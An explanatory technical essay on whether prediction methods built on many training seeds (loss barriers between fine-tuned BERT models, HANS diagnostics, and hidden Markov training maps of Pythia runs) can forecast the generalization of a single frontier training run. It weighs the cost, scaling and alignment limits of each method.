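# Can Prediction Methods Built on Many Training Seeds Be Used on a Single Frontier Training Run?

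## What is being predicted, and why does a frontier run have no siblings?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, then use an algorithm that adjusts them step by step on training data to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. This process, from the random start to the finished weights, is called a training run.

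A frontier run is the full-scale training run of a leading model. Leading developers train these models in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some of the results, and the algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point in training, so that they can resume after a failure or examine the model before the run ends.

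The main sources of randomness in a training run are the initial weights and the order of the data. A random number generator produces both, and a number called the seed determines its output. Sibling runs have the same architecture, size, data and settings and differ only in their seed. A seed ensemble is a set of sibling runs that researchers train to compare the outcomes.

The seed number itself carries no information, and almost any disturbance has the same effect as changing it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effects of initial weights and data order for a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each test. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*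 (Jordan, 2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which flipping a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement between finished networks as using a new seed, though the result depended on how long training lasted.

Methods that use seed ensembles are meant to predict how the finished model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. If only loss mattered, there would be little to predict, because a spread of 0.008 in loss is tiny and one run would be as good as another.

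### Two rules that fit the same data

Researchers call inputs in-distribution when they resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution when they differ from it in a way that matters. A model can do well on in-distribution inputs by following a rule that fails on out-of-distribution ones.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by the shortcut of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. If the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the right answer is no, but the shortcut still gives yes. A model's generalization strategy is the rule it applies to new inputs when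 several rules fit its training data equally well.

Real training data can leave such a choice almost open. In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the researchers counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks. These are weaker evidence against the shortcut, because a model can fit them by treating a lone "not" as a contradiction and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

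To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers built a diagnostic set called HANS. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of them. On that half, a model that strictly follows the shortcuts scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 50%. The researchers chose the vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly go with every verb, and they used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MNLI training data, so strange words or silly scenarios do not explain a failure. Four quite different models, all with good MNLI scores, mostly scored under 10% on the pairs where the shortcuts fail.

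### A hundred copies of BERT

That result left open whether a low HANS score reflected the architecture and the data or just one unlucky seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and fine-tuned it on MNLI a hundred times. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training that fits a pretrained model to a particular task. The hundred runs shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

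| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, pairs where word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| of these: prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| of these: passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The ordinary test did not usefully distinguish these models. Two runs picked at random gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All hundred runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all hundred were wrong on 526. But some runs were always wrong on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", while one was right about two-thirds of the time.

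The example about the judge and the actor is a passive sentence. Every run followed the shortcut on passives, so the seed hardly mattered there. It mattered a great deal for sentences with swapped subjects and objects, even though the same shortcut causes the errors in both cases. A method for predicting differences between sibling runs is therefore useful for the swapped sentences, where the runs differ, but not for the passives.

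Many runs also didn't consistently follow one rule. Their scores on swapped nouns fell between what the strict shortcut would produce and chance, and even the best run scored 66%, not far above guessing. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a clearer split. Its artificial data were compatible with two generalizations, and some networks of a given type strongly preferred one while their siblings strongly preferred the other. Such outcomes are bimodal, meaning that they fall into two separate clusters instead of around one average. A forecaster then has to predict which cluster a run will land in, which is simpler than predicting its place on a continuous scale.

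McCoy and colleagues suggest that the seed has so much influence because the loss has many low points that the training algorithm is equally likely to reach, and small chance differences early in training determine where a run ends up. They also suspected that the spread would have been wider had they repeated BERT's pretraining each time. They did not test the first idea directly or try the second. The difference between fine-tuning and pretraining matters here because siblings of a pretraining run are scarce, while anyone with a pretrained model can produce siblings of a short fine-tuning run with fairly little compute.

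The finding extends beyond BERT. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed of an image classifier can substantially change its performance on corrupted images. It also finds that medical imaging models are underdetermined in ways that matter in practice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights, accuracy varied more between seeds than under any tested change of data or recipe. These results do not show whether full pretraining runs at large scale vary in the same way.

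Jordan's results suggest that a developer would struggle to spot an unusual run by its ordinary test score. Jordan trained small image classifiers 60,000 times under one configuration and split the test set in two. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. Nearly all the apparent difference between seeds was noise from the finite size of the test set. The runs did differ when training was unstable or when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

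### The price of a second run

McCoy and colleagues could look at a hundred outcomes because each run was small. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million. The estimate multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of roughly two dollars an hour. It rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so it could be far off. At that price, a hundred-seed ensemble would cost $49 billion, and it would be impractical even if the estimate is much too high. Training costs are also rising 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026.

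Time is the other obstacle. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models train for more than 100 days. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because hardware and algorithms improve in the meantime. To repeat a run, a developer must either wait twice as long or use twice as many chips to train both models at once. The second model would have about the same test scores as the first.

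A large developer could probably still afford to repeat a frontier run once, but it could not afford a hundred repeats. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final runs, including pretraining and later stages, that produced its released models. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. The rest of the spending went on things like experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Developers prefer to spend the money on finding out what to train next, and a repeat is a poor way to do that.

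The same reasoning applies far below the frontier. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed pretraining, uses one seed per configuration for models of up to 551 million weights, and uses its compute to tune the settings rather than running more seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs in its main experiments and adds two more seeds only to check one configuration.

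Outsiders face a further barrier because, even with enough money, they could not train a true sibling of a model without its training recipe. Stanford HAI reports that developers released no training code for 80 of 95 notable models from 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### What siblings do in a prediction method

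How much a method's predictions worsen without siblings depends on what it uses them for. Here, *m* is a measurement of a run before it ends, such as a statistic of its weights, and *y* is the outcome to be predicted, such as the finished model's accuracy on HANS.

Siblings can serve as labelled examples. Each finished run contributes a pair (*m*, *y*), and researchers use many such pairs to fit a function *f* that forecasts *y* from *m*. To forecast a new run's outcome, they then need only that run's own *m*. The labelled runs don't have to be siblings of the new one. They could be much smaller models trained elsewhere, provided the relationship between *m* and *y* is the same at both sizes. This is a large assumption, but an experiment can test it.

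Siblings can also supply a baseline. Suppose the weights of a run have a total magnitude of 40 at some checkpoint. Without a comparison, a developer can't tell whether that is unusual. If siblings at the same point average 30 with a standard deviation of 2, the run is five standard deviations above the mean and worth investigating, but if the standard deviation is 10, the run is ordinary. The usual formula is *z* = (*m* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *m* is the run's value and *μ* and *σ* are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. Such baselines matter for methods that use weight statistics, including training maps, which are diagrams of the hidden states a run passes through. A single frontier run gives *m* but not *μ* or *σ*. A developer could estimate them from smaller models or from the run's own past, but typical values may change with model size or stage of training.

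The hardest case is a method that compares two runs directly. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured loss barriers between pairs of the hundred BERT models. A loss barrier is the rise in loss on the straight line between the weights of two trained models. Pairs with low barriers between them tended to behave alike on HANS. The measurement is a function of two runs, *d*(*A*, *B*), so it cannot be computed without *B*. Experience with other models does not help, because it does not supply *B*. A small model cannot serve as *B* either, because it has fewer weights than the large one, so no straight line joins the two. *B* must be another network of the same shape, which for a frontier model means either another very expensive model or something made from the run itself.

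A method can need siblings for more than one purpose. Juneja and colleagues clustered the models by their pairwise distances, then used HANS scores to establish what each cluster had learned. Their method needs siblings both as partners for measuring distance and as labelled examples.

### This run, or runs like it

A forecast of how often runs of a given recipe turn out a certain way is easy to confuse with a forecast of how one particular run will turn out.

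Suppose a developer has fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and is about to do it again. The earlier runs support a decent estimate of the first kind, which is an expected score of about 19% on swapped subjects and objects, with anything from 0% to 66% possible. The developer can make this estimate before training starts, and it helps in deciding whether to use the recipe at all. But the estimate is the same for every seed, so it can't distinguish a run that will score 0% from one that will score 66%. A developer who has already trained one model and must decide whether to release it needs to make that distinction. This requires a measurement of that particular run that varies with the outcome, and the measurement should be judged by how much better it predicts the score than the average does.

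Rare outcomes make the distinction clearer. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, who trained 5,000 small recurrent networks on a task that required combining known operations in new ways. Most failed, and a small number generalized well. Forecasting failure for all 5,000 would have been right nearly every time but would have missed every exception.

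## How do loss barriers between runs reveal what each has learned?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the hundred BERT models' different behaviour on HANS showed in their weights, using only ordinary MNLI examples. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how well each mixture did on those examples.

### The straight line between two models

Let *A* and *B* be the lists of weights of two trained models with the same architecture. Linear interpolation averages the lists, weight by weight:

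*W*(*α*) = *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*, with *α* between 0 and 1

At *α* = 1 the result is *A*, at *α* = 0 it is *B*, and at *α* = ½ every weight lies halfway between its values in the two models. Nobody trained the networks in between, but each is a complete network of the same shape, so researchers can run it on data and compute its loss *L*. The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

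BH(*A*, *B*) = max over *α* of { *L*(*W*(*α*)) − [*αL*(*A*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*B*)] }

Suppose *A* has a loss of 0.50, *B* has 0.54 and the network at the midpoint has 0.90. The average of the losses of *A* and *B* is 0.52, so the loss at the midpoint is 0.38 above that average. If the excess is smaller everywhere else on the line, the barrier height is 0.38.

This measure can miss a bump. Suppose both ends have a loss of 0.50, and the loss along the line falls to 0.42, climbs back to 0.50 in the middle, falls to 0.42 again and returns to 0.50. It never exceeds the average of the ends, so the barrier height is zero, yet a hill of 0.08 separates the two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

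CG(*A*, *B*) = max over *β* and *γ* of BH(*W*(*β*), *W*(*γ*))

In this example, the convexity gap between the dips is 0.08. The refinement matters in practice because mixtures of two BERT models often had a lower loss than either model.

A hundred models form 4,950 pairs. For each pair, the researchers computed the loss at every tenth of the line between the two models, on a random sample of 512 examples. The comparisons took 114 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) in total, while fine-tuning a hundred models for another task in the study took about 500 GPU-hours.

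### What the clusters had learned

Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst models on the HANS word-overlap pairs and found that barriers were low within each group but high between the two groups. They sorted all the models using spectral clustering, which treats a small convexity gap between two models as a strong link. It computes a few coordinates for each model so that strongly linked models lie close together, then divides the points into groups. Each model also gets a position score, which is its distance from the centre of one cluster minus its distance from the centre of the other.

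The researchers repeated the procedure on two other tasks. In QQP, a model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, so a pair might be "Can a dog make a cat ill?" and "Can a cat make a dog ill?" In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The sentences in its diagnostic set come from linguistics papers that were not used for the training data.

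| | MNLI | QQP | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Diagnostic score, larger cluster | 30.1% | 0.436 | 0.537 |
| Diagnostic score, smaller cluster | 9.6% | 0.424 | 0.576 |
| Ordinary score, larger cluster | 84.4% | 0.879 | 0.601 |
| Ordinary score, smaller cluster | 83.9% | 0.872 | 0.600 |
| Correlation of position with diagnostic score | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

MNLI scores are accuracies, QQP scores are F1 (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses), and CoLA scores are correlations between predicted and true labels. The correlations in the last row are absolute values.

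The clearest result is on MNLI, where the barrier separated two clusters of models that had each learned a flawed rule. The smaller cluster held 12 models, none of which scored above about 16% on the word-overlap pairs. They behaved as if each sentence were an unordered bag of words. The other 88 were more sensitive to sentence structure, but their shortcut was to accept any phrase that forms a grammatical unit of the first sentence. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude from "If the actor slept, the judge left" that the actor slept. Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on such pairs, probably because they had not learned enough grammar to make the mistake.

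Cluster membership was a useful but imprecise predictor of HANS scores. A correlation of 0.67 means position accounts for about 45% of the variation in those scores, and scores within the larger cluster still had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic set, and on CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model, the one that generalized best.

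Juneja and colleagues also tested sharpness, which measures the most the loss can rise after a very small change to the weights. Some researchers expect models with low sharpness to generalize better. Sharpness can be measured on a single model, so it would have been a far more convenient predictor for a frontier run. But its correlation with the HANS word-overlap score was only 0.24, so it explained about 6% of the variation in that score.

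The smaller clusters may simply contain slightly worse models. Juneja and colleagues found that position correlated even more strongly with ordinary scores, at 0.74 on MNLI and 0.86 on QQP, though they measured those scores and the gaps on the same validation data. They have a good answer for MNLI, since a generally worse model should not do better on the grammatical-unit pairs. The explanation is harder to dismiss for QQP, where every model in the smaller cluster fell at least five standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the ordinary test, while the best of them fell only 0.6 below it on the diagnostic set. Someone with all hundred QQP models could have sorted them by ordinary score without measuring any barriers, but someone with only one could not have known that 0.872 was a low score.

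Convexity gaps could show that runs have split into groups before anyone has thought of a test for the difference, because computing them doesn't require a diagnostic set. On MNLI, they worked about equally well when the researchers computed them from the training data alone, with a correlation of 0.70. But a developer who already has a diagnostic set such as HANS can run it on a single finished model, without any sibling runs.

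### Can the outcome be known early?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether models in the smaller cluster only needed more training to move to the larger one. They compared the QQP models after 15,000 steps, after 25,000, and at the end of training, after 34,110. Some models that relied on the shortcut and lay near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that runs get trapped in the clusters, and that the heuristic a model will end up with can be detected early in training.

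There is reasonable evidence for trapping but little for early detection. The earliest checkpoint came 44% of the way through fine-tuning, and the result concerns QQP, where the clusters barely differed on the diagnostic set. The paper plots the movements but gives no error rate for forecasts from the earlier checkpoints. The forecast would also be least reliable for runs near the boundary, the ones a developer would most want to know about.

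Early detection also requires sibling runs saved at a comparable point in training, which is practical for fine-tuning. Once a developer has checkpoints from a hundred reference runs, placing one more run among them takes a hundred new comparisons, or one or two GPU-hours if each comparison uses as much compute as in the original study. A developer could in principle do the same for a short fine-tuning stage of a much larger model, if large models form such clusters at all.

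Loss barriers may not reveal what each run has learned when models are larger or pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pretraining, although the barriers between those copies were about as high as those between the BERT models. They also compared BERT models of four sizes. Barriers separated all the kinds of models they paired at the smallest size, but disappeared in BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights. This could mean that larger models settle on the same rule, or that they still follow different rules and barriers no longer show the difference.

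Work on newer models fits the trend but doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models tolerate random changes to their weights within a certain range, and conjectures that harmless fine-tuning stays inside that range. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between specialized versions of language models made with LoRA, which restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, and the paper concludes that the models remained in one basin, a connected region of low loss. Yet Juneja and colleagues found two basins among the BERT models on MNLI, where the convexity gaps reached only about 0.16. The losses come from different tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a single barrier is evidently hard to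 interpret without others from the same kind of model. A developer who managed to obtain one sibling would still have no other barriers to compare with.

### A second pretraining run would not be enough

A small replica has too few weights to serve as the missing *B* for a frontier model. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found a partial way around this. They rewrote a small image transformer as an equivalent model of twice the width, then interpolated between it and a model trained at that width. The loss rose noticeably near the widened model, and they found a path without a barrier only by keeping the mixtures closer to the other one. A useful replica of a frontier model would be hundreds or thousands of times smaller and would usually have fewer layers as well, so this technique is far from making it a suitable *B*.

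The BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights, so a given weight plays roughly the same role in each of them. A developer who paid for a second full pretraining run would lack this advantage, because when models start from different random initializations, the same roles end up in different weights.

Two networks can behave identically and still have a large loss barrier between them. Consider a network with two hidden units, or neurons. Each multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second weight. The network's output is the sum of the two. Let both weights of the first unit be 1 and both weights of the second be −1. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3, so the network always returns its input. Swapping the two units gives a network that computes the same function, but every weight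 has changed sign. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is zero for every input and the loss is high.

Real networks have thousands of units in each layer and can store them in any order. They also have other symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave their behaviour unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for some kinds of network, such symmetries can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), barrier-free lines usually appear only when two models share the early part of their training or when someone has first aligned their weights. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) avoids the problem of unrelated starting weights by measuring barriers between slightly perturbed copies of one run.

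Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style language models from scratch and found a loss barrier of 4.35 between them. This means that the worst mixture of their weights gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability about 77 times lower, on a geometric average, than the original models do. A barrier this large is very weak evidence about whether the models follow the same rule.

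### Putting the neurons in the same order

*Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced methods to try to remove these accidental barriers. They match each neuron in one network with a similar neuron in the other, then reorder the second network to line up with the first. This makes the two networks' weights comparable without changing the second network's behaviour. If the barrier that remained after matching reflected only what the models had learned, the method of Juneja and colleagues would work for pretraining siblings too. Juneja and colleagues tried this kind of matching on their BERT models and found the neurons already in order, so differences in neuron order probably do not explain the models' clusters.

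For independent runs, reordering has worked best on unusually wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) recounts that earlier researchers had to make ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 32 times wider than normal before the barrier became small enough. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers remain large after reordering at normal and twice-normal width. *Git Re-Basin* reports that barrier-free lines emerge as training proceeds, but that its methods could not find them at the start, when a forecast would be most useful.

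Aligning transformers takes more than reordering neurons, because their internal vectors can also be rotated without changing the output. In the GPT-2 experiment, the best alignment based on weight similarity reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 1.57. Theus and colleagues then trained the alignment to lower the loss of the mixtures, which reduced the barrier to 0.41. With small image transformers, they reached zero. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adjusts both models in this way instead of only one. It reports barriers near zero for language models with 160 million weights and small barriers for models with billions. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, also need those parts matched. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) first pairs up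 the parts and then aligns the neurons inside each pair. Its experiments used a mixture-of-experts layer in only one position of the network.

These results are useful for merging two models but less useful for telling them apart. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue that if a barrier remains after accounting for all symmetries, the two models must rely on different features of the input. They tested this with two image classifiers, one trained on pictures in which the position of a small coloured box gave away the answer, and the other on the same pictures without the box. Moving the box at random badly hurt the first classifier and made no difference to the second. A curved path of low loss joined the two classifiers, but no straight one did, even after their neurons were reordered.

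A developer would have to know that the alignment was complete to apply this argument to two pretraining runs, and that assumption can easily be wrong. When Theus and colleagues aligned image transformers by matching their weights, a loss barrier of 0.36 remained on one dataset. That barrier might have looked like evidence that the models had learned different strategies, but a better alignment removed it.

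The absence of a barrier is also inconclusive. Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that sufficiently wide image classifiers can have almost no barrier between them, even without reordering their neurons, once the researchers correct the mixed network's confidence. The mixed network behaves like an ensemble, which runs both models and combines their answers, so the two models need not have learned the same rule. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) searched for the neuron order that minimizes interference between two models. By adding the reordered weights together, they successfully merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing.

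Clusters are harder to establish than pairwise distances because they involve many models at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence supports aligning networks in pairs, with a possibly different reordering of neurons for each pair. This would be enough to fill in a table of distances, but showing that a whole group of runs lies in one basin requires a single ordering of each network that works with all the others. The paper found the first signs that this may be possible. In groups of three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks became wider.

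## Can statistics of the weights flag an unusual run?

Measuring a loss barrier takes two models, but a developer can compute the average size of the weights, or their spread, from one checkpoint. These statistics take little compute and need no test data. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, recorded them throughout training to find out why some seeds lead to faster learning than others.

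### From checkpoints to a training map

The method starts with 14 statistics for every checkpoint:

| What they describe | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Size and sparsity of the weights | *L*₁ norm (based on absolute values), *L*₂ norm (based on squares), ratio of the two |
| Distribution of the weights | mean, median, variance |
| Distribution of the biases (constants that the network adds to its units' inputs) | mean, median, variance |
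| What the weight matrices do to their inputs | trace, spectral norm, ratio of the two, mean and variance of the singular values |

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them.

A norm may be in the hundreds while a variance is in the thousandths, so the researchers convert every statistic to a *z*, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. They compute the mean and standard deviation over the run's own checkpoints, or over the first 1,000 if there are more. A *z* of 2 therefore means the statistic is high for this run, though it may be low compared with other runs.

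The researchers then fit a hidden Markov model, which treats each run as a sequence of moves between a few states that can't be observed directly. Each state has typical values for the 14 statistics and a typical pattern of variation around them. The model assumes that the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current state. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess, estimates which state each checkpoint belongs to, recalculates the typical values and transition probabilities, and repeats. Because the model is fitted to runs from many seeds together, "state 2" means the same thing in all of them.

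Someone has to choose the number of states. More states always fit the data better, so the researchers use the Bayesian information criterion, which charges for complexity:

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *n* is the number of observations and *L* is the probability of the data under the model. The researchers held out a fifth of the runs and chose the number of states that gave the lowest BIC on those runs. In their main experiments, this number was between three and six. The training map shows each state as a point and each transition that at least one run made as an arrow.

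To connect the map with an outcome, they calculate the share of each run's checkpoints that fall in each state. A run with 100 checkpoints, of which 20 fall in state 1, 30 in state 2 and 50 in state 3, becomes the list 0.2, 0.3, 0.5. The list omits the order in which the run visited the states. A linear regression then finds the weighted sum of the shares that best matches the outcome across seeds.

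### Detours in modular addition

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 40 seeds to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks often learn this task by grokking, meaning they memorize the training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones. The researchers studied convergence time, the point at which accuracy on held-out examples passed 90%.

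Some runs converged thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. All started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest went straight from 1 to 3, while slower ones went through state 2, or through 5 and then 2. The *L*₂ norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations when runs moved from state 1 to state 3, by 0.59 when they moved to state 2, and by 2.08 when they moved to state 5. Runs with a smaller or larger drop than on the direct route learned more slowly.

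Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. States 2 and 5 meet both conditions. Runs that spend more time in state 1 also tend to converge later, but state 1 isn't a detour because every run starts there.

In the regression, the time spent in each state accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in convergence time (*R*² = 0.977). For ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 photographs with 40 seeds, *R*² was 0.094, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The map could barely distinguish the ResNet18 runs because all 40 had passed through the same states in the same order.

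The difference came more from the training recipe than from the task. The researchers removed batch normalization and residual connections, two standard components that stabilize training, from the image classifier, and its map now forked at the start. Runs on the slow branch took about 7,260 steps on average to converge, compared with 3,530 on the fast branch, and *R*² rose to 0.905. When the researchers added layer normalization to the modular addition network and trained it on smaller batches, it learned about 30 times faster and the forks disappeared. Frontier models also use normalization and residual connections, so a developer might expect their maps to have few forks.

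Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting convergence from earlier checkpoints. The shares cover the whole run, including the part after it has converged. A modular addition run that reaches state 3 late has less time left there, so the shares partly reflect when the run converged. The high *R*² is good evidence that the states correspond to something real in training, but it doesn't show how early a developer could have recognized a slow run.

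### Fifty runs of a language model

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pretraining. It extended Pythia, a family of openly released language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens, and saved 154 checkpoints.

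Average benchmark accuracy varied little between seeds, although siblings often disagreed on individual answers. On the four benchmarks where all sizes did better than guessing, the researchers counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) picked out the same two by comparing the probabilities that the finished 410M models assign to text. Seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the other models than those models were from one another.

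The outliers' training maps looked different too. Van der Wal and colleagues used maps with five states at every model size. Normal runs passed through the states in order, from 0 to 4. The two outliers entered state 2 too soon, never reached state 3, and jumped to state 4 before falling back to an earlier state. The variance of the singular values rose during the jump, then dropped sharply as the runs' benchmark scores collapsed.

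According to the paper, the outliers left the normal path long before their scores fell. Such an early sign would be very useful in a frontier run, but there is little evidence that a developer could have acted on it. The 410M transitions were irregular even among the eight normal runs. On average, these runs moved from state 0 to state 1 at step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 22,600, and to state 2 at step 35,000, with a standard deviation of 24,100. An early arrival in state 2 is hard to recognize as a warning when normal arrival times are so spread out. In the 160M models, the same two moves varied by less than 1,000 steps, so the timing was less regular in the larger models. The paper compares the maps with benchmark scores and does not establish that the maps showed a problem before the loss spikes, which any developer would notice anyway.

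The researchers tested early prediction, and it mostly failed. When they calculated the time in each state from only part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps (84%) to predict the final score reliably. Normal runs had usually entered their last state by then, at about step 114,000. A frontier developer who learned of a problem at that stage would already have spent most of the money for the run.

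### What carried over from small models to larger ones

Hu and colleagues suggested that a state model fitted on one size of network might be reused on another, because fitting one on many seeds of a very large model may be infeasible. Van der Wal and colleagues tried this by fitting a hidden Markov model on the ten runs of a smaller model and using it to assign every checkpoint of the ten 410M runs to a state. They then calculated how long each run spent in each state and regressed the 410M runs' final scores on those times.

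| Runs used to fit the states | *R*² for those runs' own scores | *R*² for the 410M runs' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 31M | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 70M | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 160M | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 0.99 | 0.99 |

States learned from models a thirteenth of the size thus worked almost as well as states learned from the 410M runs. No run at the smaller sizes was an outlier, so the state models were learned without any example of a training failure, yet three of the four still separated the failed runs from the normal ones. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone with a single large run and many small ones.

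The result is narrower than an *R*² of 0.97 suggests, because only the states came from the small models. The researchers used the known final scores of the ten 410M runs to fit the regression that links states to scores, and *R*² measures how well it fits those same ten runs. The five shares add up to one, so each run has four free numbers. With ten runs, four numbers unrelated to the outcome would still produce an *R*² of about 4/9, or 0.44, on average. A developer with one frontier run has no final scores from other runs of the same model on which to fit the regression. The developer could instead use a regression fitted on the small runs, but the middle column gives little reason to trust it. Van der Wal and colleagues themselves regard only the 410M map as predictive of its own runs' scores.

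Most of the fit also comes from one run. The paper lists what it calls a regression coefficient for each seed, but a regression on states has no coefficient for a seed. These numbers are almost certainly the fitted scores, because they add up to zero for each state model and their squares reproduce the reported *R*² values. With the 410M states, seed 4 has a fitted score of −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57, and the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 4 accounts for about 82% of their sum of squares.

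With these numbers, a rule that flagged seed 4 as a failure and gave the other nine runs the same score would have an *R*² of about 0.9. If it also flagged seed 3 and gave the remaining eight the same score, *R*² would be about 0.98. A method can therefore reach an *R*² of 0.96 or 0.97 without distinguishing between any of the normal runs. The states learned from 14M runs did badly because they missed the worst run, seed 4, giving it a score of −0.21 and seed 3 a score of −1.12.

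The method transferred well enough to flag two runs whose training had visibly gone wrong. This is useful, but the hundred BERT models pose a harder problem because they differed on HANS despite scoring similarly on ordinary tests. Van der Wal and colleagues predicted average benchmark accuracy and did not test which of several possible rules a model had learned.

The average course of training also carried over well between sizes. The researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal representations, and the curves of this measure over training had an average correlation of 0.99 across sizes. But a small model may still give no sign that a particular large run will fail. The smaller runs with seeds 3 and 4 were all normal, so training smaller models first with the same seed numbers would not have revealed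 the problem in the 410M runs.

### What can one unfinished run be compared with?

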